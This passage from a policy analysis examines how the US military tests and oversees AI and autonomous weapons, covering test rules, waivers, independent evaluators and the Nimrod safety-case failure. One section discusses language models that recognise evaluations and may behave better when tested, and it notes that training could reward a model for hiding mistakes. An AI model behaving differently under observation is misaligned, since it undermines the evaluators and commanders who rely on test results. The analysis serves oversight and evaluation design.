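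Other provisions leave more to the program manager. The manager develops the criteria for retesting and could decide that only a new camera requires it, in which case the model could be retrained twelve times in a year without an operational test. If the program is on the oversight list, the test office can object when it reviews the strategy, but the list is now much shorter and the office has fewer people to read the plans. The manager also takes part in choosing the "trusted agent" who helps maintain the test datasets. The manual sets no minimum number of trials or pass mark. Using the same figures for every weapon would make little sense, but without set figures the parties have to negotiate them each time.

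The manual still seems to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists the manual's parent instruction without a replacement, and a newer Department of War instruction still refers testers to it. This evidence is indirect because neither document mentions the AI manual. The manual may change soon as part of the testing policy revision that the Pentagon described to GAO.

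### How the guidebooks and the CNAS report differ

Two Pentagon guidebooks from 2025 cover the earlier, developmental tests, but their advice does not bind program offices. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own recommendations in *Safe and Effective* in March 2025.

| Document | Scope | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Operational and live-fire tests, mainly of models trained on labelled examples | Data withheld from developers, tests with real users, monitoring after fielding |
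| AI guidebook, February 2025 | Developmental tests of machine learning | Testers involved from the start, testable requirements, mathematical proofs to supplement trials |
| Autonomy guidebook, September 2025 | Mainly developmental tests of systems that act physically without continuous human control | Repeated testing, simulation, attacks on the system, safeguards that operate while it runs |
| CNAS report | Design, buying and testing of AI and autonomous systems | Disclosure in contracts, shared simulation tools, measures that testers and operators help to revise |

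The guidebooks' definitions differ in ways that would matter to a program office. The Department of Defense's February guidebook treats AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software that presents nothing new for testers. Patriot's automation in 2003 would probably have fallen into this category. The Department of Defense's September guidebook includes complex hand-written rules but leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so it would not cover the carrier's sight.

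CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) proposes that the Pentagon avoid the argument over definitions by listing the characteristics that make a system hard to test. The Pentagon would use the list to find such systems without relying on vendors or program offices to report them. Contracts would also require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI".

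This proposal is sensible because a program office could otherwise avoid the manual's requirements by describing its sight as ordinary image processing. But the program office also manages the contract, so someone else would need to check the disclosures. CNAS also wants to exclude older uses of AI that are well understood. Before 2003, the Army thought it understood Patriot well, so a long service record should not be enough to exclude a system.

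The Pentagon warns in its September guidebook that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. CNAS, by contrast, wants test-safety rules to reflect the fact that losing an uncrewed vehicle does not kill a crew. Looser rules could allow more trials in harsher conditions, which would ease the shortage of evidence. They would suit a small drone over an empty range better than an air-defence system near an airport.

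The guidebooks and CNAS recommend involving testers early. Early involvement, like combined developmental and operational testing, makes faults cheaper to fix but risks turning the testers into co-designers. The manual's withheld dataset offers some protection, because testers can advise the developer for years and still keep the final test secret.

### When a model may recognise the test

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind commercial chatbots, are also harder to test because they can sometimes recognise an evaluation. Some have written during one that it looked like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results may not carry over to real use. Recognising a test gives a model the opportunity to behave better, but does not prove that it did.

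This hardly applies to the carrier's sight, which labels pictures one at a time and has no general knowledge of what an evaluation is. The sight might recognise vehicles by the background of a familiar test range, which would also make its score misleading, but testers can deal with that by taking pictures elsewhere.

The risk that a model will recognise a test and behave differently is much more relevant if the military uses a general-purpose model to plan missions, summarise intelligence or direct other software. Military tests contain many clues that they are tests, such as invented country names, tidy scenarios and the coordinates of well-known ranges. Testers could replace some of these with records of real missions, compare the model's behaviour with and without the clues, and continue to monitor it in service. But a model may also suspect a test during real operations, so removing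 the clues might not be enough.

The manual is little help to testers here because it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The test office planned to add both once its procedures for them had matured. The Pentagon has also adopted a rule on deploying new models within 30 days, which leaves very little time to work out a test method for each one.

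## Who tests military AI now, and who can waive the tests?

Suppose the Army gives its carrier both the AI sight that outlines enemy vehicles for the gunner and an AI planning assistant, built on a commercial language model, that suggests routes and targets to the company commander. The sight belongs to a major weapon program, so section 4171 requires an operational test of the carrier before full-rate production. That law almost certainly does not cover the assistant, because it is a software subscription.

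The company that sells the assistant has probably tested it more than anyone else. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products and lacks the methods and equipment to check the results. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, though the essay also says that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed were long overdue for removal.

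### Who pays the testers, and who wants speed?

Six groups test or review military AI, and most of them have some reason to want it in service soon.

| Group | Who pays | Whom it answers to | Does it gain from fast fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor, or the program through its contract | Its owners | Yes, through sales |
| Program office | The program's budget | Acquisition officials | Yes, its superiors judge it on schedule |
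| Service test agency | The program, for each test | The leaders of its service | Indirectly, because the service wants the weapon |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | The department's budget | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes, it must report on deployment speed |
| Test office (DOT&E) | A separate appropriation | Secretary of Defense and Congress | Very little |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | The offices that take part | Secretary of Defense | Some of the reviewers do |

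A vendor's tests can still be useful. The vendor knows the model best, can run thousands of trials in an afternoon, and may lose the customer if the product fails. But it also chooses the questions and can publish only its best results, so the buyer learns much less from a good score, as with the missile that had three chances to pass.

Hiring another company to write the tests may not remove the conflict. In February 2024 the Chief Digital and AI Office chose Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI software to the military, to develop tests for large language models. In March 2025 the Pentagon picked Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning. Three months later Meta, which develops its own language models, bought 49% of Scale. A competitor whose model scored badly on Scale's tests would have had reason to object, though none of this shows that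 the tests were biased.

The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons, but it is also supposed to get AI into use quickly, and these two jobs conflict. It reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this change an "effective demotion". Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network in *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the change had let the office "move much more quickly".

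The same under secretary also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons. The under secretary's organisation includes the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the Pentagon's test ranges, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary of the January 2026 reforms by the law firm Holland & Knight. Since January the under secretary has also been in charge of the board that can waive tests. This lets one person settle arguments quickly, but it resembles the arrangement that Congress created the test office to end. Much of the testing of AI happens within the under secretary's organisation, although the test office is still outside it.

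A small unit for responsible AI within the Chief Digital and AI Office is supposed to develop the rules for checking AI systems. The GAO found that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Kane and Chaudhry write that the unit had begun to build clearer testing processes that spring, then lost staff to the government's resignation offer and its order to return to the office. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

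Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth has ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for uncrewed systems and for defences against them. Managers of this kind are responsible for delivering weapons, so the post gives program offices a powerful sponsor and adds to the pressure to field systems.

### What the January 2026 strategy orders

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page memo setting out an AI strategy for the whole department (Department of War, 2026). It affects testing in three ways.

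First, it lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, alongside problems with data sharing, contracting, hiring and security approvals. It also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Second, the memo orders the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board may waive any requirement not set by statute and may escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The memo does not say who sits on the board, and it does not require the board to give written reasons for its waivers or to replace the requirements it waives.

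Third, it directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet this deadline becomes a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that wants more time for military testing may lose the contract to one that does not.

The memo requires the office to track how fast the department's priority projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects their missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. But soldiers may use the planning assistant constantly because it is quick and writes well, even if one in twenty of its map references is wrong. Usage figures would then look excellent, and the errors could go unnoticed unless somebody checked the map references.

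### The department's case

The strategy's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not do quite what its users intend. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (quoted in Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

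The slogan has a good argument behind it. If a vendor releases a new model every three months and approval takes a year, soldiers will always be about four versions behind the public, and possibly behind the enemy. A newer model may also have fixed faults in the old one. The memo also proposes that the department give operators a tool, collect their complaints within days and send out a correction. For a tool that drafts supply requests, this is probably better than a long formal test.

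The argument is weaker for a tool that helps choose targets, because operators may never find out that a target was wrong. It also conflates different causes of delay. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish security approval, which determines whether software endangers the network it runs on, from capability testing, which determines whether the software works. Security approval can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported getting it in under six. Speeding up these approvals could save much of the lost time without waiving any performance tests.

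The 30-day target has also been hard to meet. Hegseth said in January that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join the department's internal AI website, GenAI.mil, that month. The Pentagon did not announce its arrival until 31 August, when it also announced ChatGPT's (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The delay does not show that anyone was testing during those seven months.

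### Which tests are beyond the board's reach?

The board cannot waive a statute, so its power over a test depends on where the duty to test comes from.

| Duty | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major program before full-rate production, under a plan the director has approved | Section 4171 | No |
| Live-fire test of a covered weapon | Section 4172 | No, but the Secretary may waive the full test on the statute's own terms |
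| The director's access to records and data | Section 139 | No |
| Notice to Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and waivers under it | Defence acts for fiscal years 2024 and 2026 | No |
| Realistic tests of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently yes |
| Test data withheld from the developer, and new tests after important updates | DoD Manual 5000.101 | Apparently yes |

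The last two answers follow from the memo's wording, which makes no exception for safety rules. The department's lawyers could interpret the memo more narrowly, or a later order could narrow its scope.

The statutes protect the carrier's operational test, but little of what makes it informative for AI. The board could not excuse the Army from the test, but it could apparently waive the program's requirements to keep its test pictures secret from the developer and to retest the sight after each update. The strongest remaining protection is the director's power to reject a weak plan for the operational test.

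The protection does not apply if the Army buys the sight separately through the middle-tier pathway, or buys only the planning assistant. Congress has also exempted some new software programs from the initial operational test through the alternative pathway it ordered in December 2025. So the statutes cover small, fast software purchases, which include much military AI, less well than large, slow hardware purchases.

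### Tillipman's criticism

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, is a leading critic of the strategy. She told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was "an extraordinary pace for a department that spent years building lifecycle testing", and noted that the memo mentions no compensating controls for when the board grants a waiver. If the board waives the sight's snow test, for example, a compensating control might forbid crews to rely on the sight in winter.

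*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 legal article on the strategy, makes a wider objection that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into an exception to be negotiated. It argues that waivers require good judgement, but retirements, buyouts and layoffs are removing the officials who could exercise it. The memo also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model, which the article says shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the broader American reliance on contracts to govern AI "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

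Some power to waive tests is still necessary. Suppose the sight has begun to outline ambulances as enemy vehicles and the vendor has a correction ready. If the Army had to repeat every test before installing it, the dangerous version would stay in service for months. Tillipman's point about compensating controls still holds, because the Army could install the correction at once and test it afterwards. The memo does not require the board to insist on that later testing, though it does not forbid it.

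### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), fills some of the gaps in the statutes. It requires realistic developmental and operational tests whatever acquisition pathway a program uses and whether or not the program is on the test office's oversight list. A cheap drone in the middle-tier pathway is therefore subject to the same basic testing requirement as a major program.

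The tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator for input. Testers must also look for behaviour nobody anticipated, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data.

Changes made after the initial operational test need enough testing to show that they have not damaged critical safety features. The test office can order more trials when an update gives the weapon a new mode of operation. But it approves test plans only for major programs and those on its oversight list. For all other programs, the service that wants the weapon decides what counts as "rigorous" and "realistic" testing.

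The directive adds a senior review for some autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve each of these weapons before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

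The test office has no vote, but it advises the reviewers as part of a working group that includes the Chief Digital and AI Office, the department's lawyers and others. Two of the four reviewers run organisations that develop or buy weapons. The review may still catch problems, since the reviewers must confirm that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, but it depends on evidence that other people have produced.

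Many systems do not need the review. The carrier's sight is exempt because the gunner chooses each target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. Weapons that defend a base or vehicle against incoming attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment, not people. A system like Patriot would probably be exempt too, despite the shootdowns of 2003. The sight and Patriot would still have to go through the directive's tests.

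The directive does not cover the planning assistant if the Pentagon does not consider it a weapon. The assistant might propose a hundred targets a day, but a person would approve each strike and another system would carry it out. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would bring targeting software under the directive, but the Pentagon would then have to decide which ordinary databases and maps are also part of the chain.

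The directive may leave another gap because it requires approval before "fielding", which it defines as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". The January strategy calls for continuous experiments with operators in the field. A commander could put off the review by continuing to call a drone's deployment an experiment, although sending the drone into combat would clearly count as operational use.

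### Who can waive the senior review?

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The waiver covers only the review and does not mention the duty to test, so under the directive a weapon that skips the review should still go through realistic trials.

The January memo, however, lets the board waive requirements that are not statutory, and the directive is only department policy. Read literally, the memo means the board could waive tests that the Deputy Secretary cannot waive under the directive. The Secretary outranks the deputy who signed the directive, so the board would probably prevail in this conflict if the Secretary wanted it to.

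According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive. Earlier acts require it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and to report annually on autonomous weapons through 2029. But a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board might not count as one issued under the directive, so the Pentagon could argue that it need not tell Congress.

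A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). Nobody outside the department can say how many weapons the officials have reviewed, or whether they have refused any.

### The rewrite of the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum says the new version should respect the chain of command and keep up with changes in AI, but it does not say which tests to add or remove.

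Concerned about the deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). In late July, however, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating definitions that people inside and outside the Pentagon read differently.

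The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules, and the changes in the rewrite are not yet publicly known. If the department has issued it privately, the law still requires the department to notify the defence committees.

Other parts of NSPM-11 could help testers. It says that no company should be able to materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, soldiers will use the same planning assistant that testers examined. The memorandum also proposes an AI test range, which Congress would have to fund.

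NSPM-11 gave the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods. The National Security Agency is expert in attacks on software, which helps in finding ways to fool a model. It has less experience testing weapons by having an infantry company use them and observing what goes wrong. NSPM-11 never mentions the test office, which has done such testing since the 1980s.

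### The Senate committee's alternative

Congress could stop the board from waiving the tests by writing them into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the fiscal year 2027 defence act, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its text would give the test office a duty relating to autonomous weapons and create an incident repository.

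A statutory duty would matter most for small programs, because the test office now has authority over them only if it chooses to put them on its list. The repository could help people spot software faults that recur across units. A unit that sees a drone turn towards the wrong vehicle may blame the operator, but if another unit has recorded the same thing, somebody might notice that the software is at fault.

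The provisions the committee voted for will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the final act. Even then, the test office would need staff to carry out the new duty. Congress ordered three other measures in the previous year's act: a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate models across the department, and a committee to settle who is responsible for overseeing AI. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and established none of them.

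### What trials and combat have revealed

Several autonomous systems failed publicly in 2025. Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California that summer, one autonomous boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. Weeks earlier, a support boat had capsized and thrown its captain into the water when the autonomous boat it was towing suddenly accelerated. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error.

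In another Navy trial that May, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's software stopped working, the Wall Street Journal reported. Two of the company's drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida that November, according to Reuters. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

Anduril's reply is partly fair, because a developmental test that never produces a failure is probably too easy. The accidents are therefore weak evidence that the boats and drones will fail in war. They are better evidence about oversight, because the public learned of them from journalists' sources and so cannot tell how many trials went well, whether engineers fixed the faults, or whether anyone repeated the trials under the same conditions.

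There is even less evidence on targeting software. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting program, finds objects such as vehicles in images and other intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry write that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts.

The software has probably changed a good deal since then, and analysts may catch many of its mistakes. The Pentagon has since used the system much more heavily but has published no newer comparison. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The 60% figure is not a reliable measure of those targets' accuracy, because it comes from an older version and a different task.

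The 2024 evaluation shows that such a test is practical. The corps gave people and software the same task and counted the errors, which requires a set of correct answers and some analysts' time. A tester could repeat the test with each new version and, for many models, finish within the strategy's 30 days.

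## How should third-party evaluation of military AI be structured?

A third-party evaluator is neither the system's developer nor the organisation buying it. When a purchase depends on a test like the 18th Airborne Corps' comparison of Maven with its own analysts, the evaluator has to choose the images, see every answer before anyone can edit it, and be able to tell a general that the software is not good enough. The test office only partly qualifies because, although it is independent of the program offices, it belongs to the department that buys the weapons. In 2025 the head of that department cut most of the office's civilian posts.

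### Who appoints the evaluator, and who pays?

People who want a weapon in service should not choose its evaluator. Congress addressed this in 1983 by having the President appoint the test office's director and the Senate confirm the choice. This protected the director, but not the staff whom Hegseth laid off or the office's access to test data when the Pentagon stopped a contractor's work. A law on evaluating military AI should therefore also guarantee a minimum number of staff positions and continuous access to data.

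Such a guarantee may make the office slow, because nobody could shrink it, and Congress cannot know how many testers the office will need in ten years. Congress could tie the number of posts to the number of programs on the oversight list, but an official could then shrink the office by shortening the list. A fixed term for the director and a public record of how long each approval takes would put some pressure on the office to work faster without letting the Secretary punish it for critical findings.

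Each program pays for its own operational test, so a manager who is short of money can save some by running fewer trials. Each program could instead pay a fixed share of its budget into an account that the evaluator controls. The test office once calculated that operational testing added about 1% to the cost of programs, so the share could start there. But 1% of a $100 million drone program is only $1 million, and the Army expected to pay $7.2 million just to prepare a bridge-laying vehicle for live-fire tests. The evaluator would therefore have to pool the money, so that programs with cheap tests help pay for expensive ones.

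Program managers would object that an evaluator who spends other people's money has no reason to stop testing. The National Research Council panel wanted the Secretary of Defense to approve each use of the reserve fund it proposed, but this would let a Secretary withhold money from an inconvenient test. A spending limit for each program, with the Secretary's approval needed only above it, seems a fair compromise.

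AI companies face the same problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

### Who chooses the conditions, and what may the evaluator see?

When the Army first fired at fully loaded Bradley fighting vehicles, it aimed every shot to miss the ammunition. The evaluator should therefore make the final decision on test conditions, including which images are used to test a target-recognition model. CNAS wants the Pentagon to give developers and testers common simulation tools, including models of enemy forces. This would save money, but a developer could tune a system to the shared simulator, so the evaluator should keep some test conditions out of the simulator.

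Outside evaluators may also test a system under conditions unlike those of the war it would be used in. The Army complained that testers of the Sergeant York gun placed enemy helicopters at an unrealistic distance. To reduce this risk, intelligence agencies could list the threats and ordinary units could propose missions, with the evaluator choosing among them. The program manager could object in writing before the trial, and objections first raised after a bad result should carry less weight.

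The evaluator also needs the raw data. The test office could show that the Navy had overstated its minehunter's reliability because it could recount the hours and failures itself. An evaluator of military AI should likewise get the log of every run, including those the program office considers invalid.

The logs must also be in a usable form. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, notes that the services label their data differently, so one service may have to reformat its test images before it can check another's model. He proposes that each model come with a standard file recording its training history, its data, any components taken from other models, and the results of attacks on it.

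Developers have a stronger case for withholding the model's parameters, which a competitor or an enemy could copy. Many tests need only the model's answers. When a test requires the parameters, such as a search for images that fool the model, the evaluator could examine them on the developer's computers. The developer should not be able to refuse this after signing the contract.

### When should the test happen?

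A test has the most influence while the buyer can still decline to buy. The test verdict on the F-35 came after the fleet already existed, and the Sergeant York contract offered good prices only if the Army ordered by set dates, regardless of the test results. A better contract would start with a small order and keep the price of the remaining units fixed until after the evaluator's report.

Companies charge for holding a price during testing, and a small manufacturer with no orders for six months may have to lay off workers. Whether the delay is worth paying for depends on how likely the test is to change the decision. Suppose the Army wants 2,000 drones at $50,000 each and orders 100 for testing. If the company charges 3% more for the other 1,900 in return for holding the price, the Army pays an extra $2.85 million. If the Army instead orders all 2,000 at once and they turn out to be useless,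 it loses the $95 million it spent on those 1,900. Testing first saves money on average if the chance of such a failure is above about 3%, ignoring any military harm from the delay.

To find some faults, evaluators need access long before the product is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a general-purpose model happens too late, since some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound for a military planning assistant, because its training may have rewarded it for hiding mistakes. But early access cannot replace the later trial with soldiers, which requires something close to the real product.

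### Who may read the result?

The Navy's minehunter program ended within eight months of a critical memo that leaked, after years in which similar findings had little effect. Evaluators should not have to rely on leaks for their findings to have an effect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need to see the evidence to develop standards, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might escape human control. Weapons testers have better measures for a system that recognises tanks, but they also lack an agreed way to decide how much evidence is enough for conditions they did not test.

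Publishing a full report can get soldiers killed. If it reveals that a certain net hides a tank from the drone, the enemy will use that net. The full report should therefore go to the buyer and the defence committees, and the public should get a summary that gives the verdict, the number of trials, whether the testing was adequate, and whether anyone overrode the evaluator. Officials could remove secret details from the summary but not the verdict, and the evaluator could disclose that a removal had weakened the published evidence.

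### Should a bad result block fielding?

The case for a veto is that officials can ignore a report. The Navy kept buying the Littoral Combat Ship for years despite the test office's findings. The problem may be worse with software, because an update can reach thousands of units in a day. A report that arrives a month later will describe something troops are already using. A faulty target-recognition model also endangers civilians and allied aircrew, who have no say in the purchase.

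A veto could block useful systems. The test office called the Predator neither effective nor suitable, but within weeks the drone proved very useful in Afghanistan. Statistical error would cause more such mistakes. In the earlier missile example, a good missile with 95% reliability failed the strict 22-trial test about two times in three. If good and weak missiles were equally common, about four in ten of the missiles that an automatic veto blocked would be good.

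A veto would also change the evaluator's incentives. Investigators would blame the evaluator for deaths caused by faulty weapons it had approved, but hardly anyone would notice soldiers who died because it had delayed a good one. The evaluator would probably become more cautious, and officials would have more reason to install a friendly director or shrink the office. Another objection is democratic, because voters can remove a government that takes foolish risks in war but cannot remove a tester.

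A bad finding would suspend fielding and further purchases until a named senior official lifted the suspension in writing. This would be better than either a veto or a report that officials can ignore. The official would have to identify the fault, explain why the risk was worth taking, say how troops should limit that risk, and send Congress a copy of the explanation. The live-fire law already works somewhat like this, because the Secretary must justify to Congress any waiver of the full test.

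A determined Secretary could still field a bad weapon, and signing waivers could become routine. Each waiver should therefore expire after a few months, and the evaluator should publish how many are in force. The director should keep the existing veto over weak test plans, because the program manager can end the delay a veto causes by proposing a better test.

### When does an update need a new test?

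Testers found that a recent F-35 software release broke functions that had worked before, so even a routine update needs some checking. Someone other than the program manager should decide how much checking each update gets.

The evaluator could decide whether a new version needs a field trial by running it and the old version on the same secret images. Two versions with the same overall score can make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 200 of 4,000 images wrong, a score of 95%. The new version may have corrected 150 of the old mistakes and made 150 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve labelling ambulances as armoured vehicles, the new version is much more dangerous. The evaluator should therefore look at every image that the two versions label differently, and order a field trial if the new mistakes are serious or numerous.

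Secret test images become less useful with repeated use, because a developer who keeps submitting versions until one passes has in effect trained on the test. The evaluator has to limit the number of attempts and regularly replace the images. It also needs recent examples from the field, since stored images won't show the enemy's newest camouflage.

Some systems need less evaluation than this. Courtney proposes certifying office chatbots in 72 hours and giving logistics and intelligence aids a 15-day review when they move between services. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through the full process. These tiers are sensible, but a planning assistant that suggests targets could be misclassified as an intelligence aid, so the evaluator should decide which tier applies.

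### Four kinds of evaluator

| Model | Main strength | Main weakness | Who can end its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory government office | Legal right to data, and a duty to report to Congress | Few AI specialists, and budgets that the department can squeeze | Congress can abolish it, and the department can shrink it |
| Non-profit research centre under contract | Long-serving experts with no product to sell | Depends on one customer | The department, by stopping the contract |
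| Commercial assessor | Can hire quickly and work for many clients | Wants the client's next contract | Whoever pays it |
| Evaluators embedded in an AI company | See training and internal use | See little of the weapon or its users | The company, unless a law or contract prevents it |

Of the four models, only a government office can have legal power over a program manager. But it is a poor place to keep rare specialists if a single order can remove them. A research centre can keep them for decades and lend them to whichever program needs them, but it depends on contracts that the Pentagon can stop, as it did with the Institute for Defense Analyses. The two models work best together, with the centre keeping the experts and the test images and the office holding the authority.

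### The Nimrod and its independent adviser

The best-known failure of a commercial assessor in a military program involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a four-engined surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. The crew tried to reach Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded on the way, killing all 14 people aboard. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and touched a very hot air pipe. The pipe was in a cramped bay near the wing and had been a hazard for decades.

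The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that is supposed to identify every serious hazard and show with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it in the early 2000s for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft. The ministry's independent adviser on the work was QinetiQ, a company the government had created in 2001 from most of its defence research laboratories.

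The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the work as finished at a 2004 meeting without making this clear. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and failed to check what it received.

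QinetiQ was supposed to catch such problems. According to Haddon-Cave, it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting, and later supported BAE Systems' reports without reading them. He also found that nearly everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

QinetiQ was independent of the manufacturer but not of the team that wanted the safety case finished. Its approval did some harm by giving the ministry a reason to stop checking. Commercial incentives do not fully explain the failure, since nothing prevented QinetiQ from reading the reports, and the ministry's own staff had failed too. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation that had distracted the ministry from safety. He recommended an independent regulator for military aircraft, and the ministry established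 the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

One example cannot show that companies are always bad assessors, and an operational test might have caught errors that a reader of the safety case missed. But the example is relevant to AI because the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases, which, like safety cases, are structured arguments that a system is trustworthy. An assessor that signs an assurance case should have to list the evidence it read, the tests it repeated, and the hazards that remain unresolved.

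Accenture's work for Anthropic will be another test of the commercial model. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology.

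### What can evaluators inside an AI company learn?

Embedded evaluators work on site at the company they evaluate, with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and that METR will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into those categories.

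These terms are better than the earlier ones. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an internal report. Anthropic could veto the whole review, although it made no redactions. The embedded team saw far more but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers.

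METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. So the arrangement allows a critical verdict, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

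Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last point matters most for weapons. Anthropic has compared the METR team to bank examiners, but a bank cannot revoke its examiners' legal powers.

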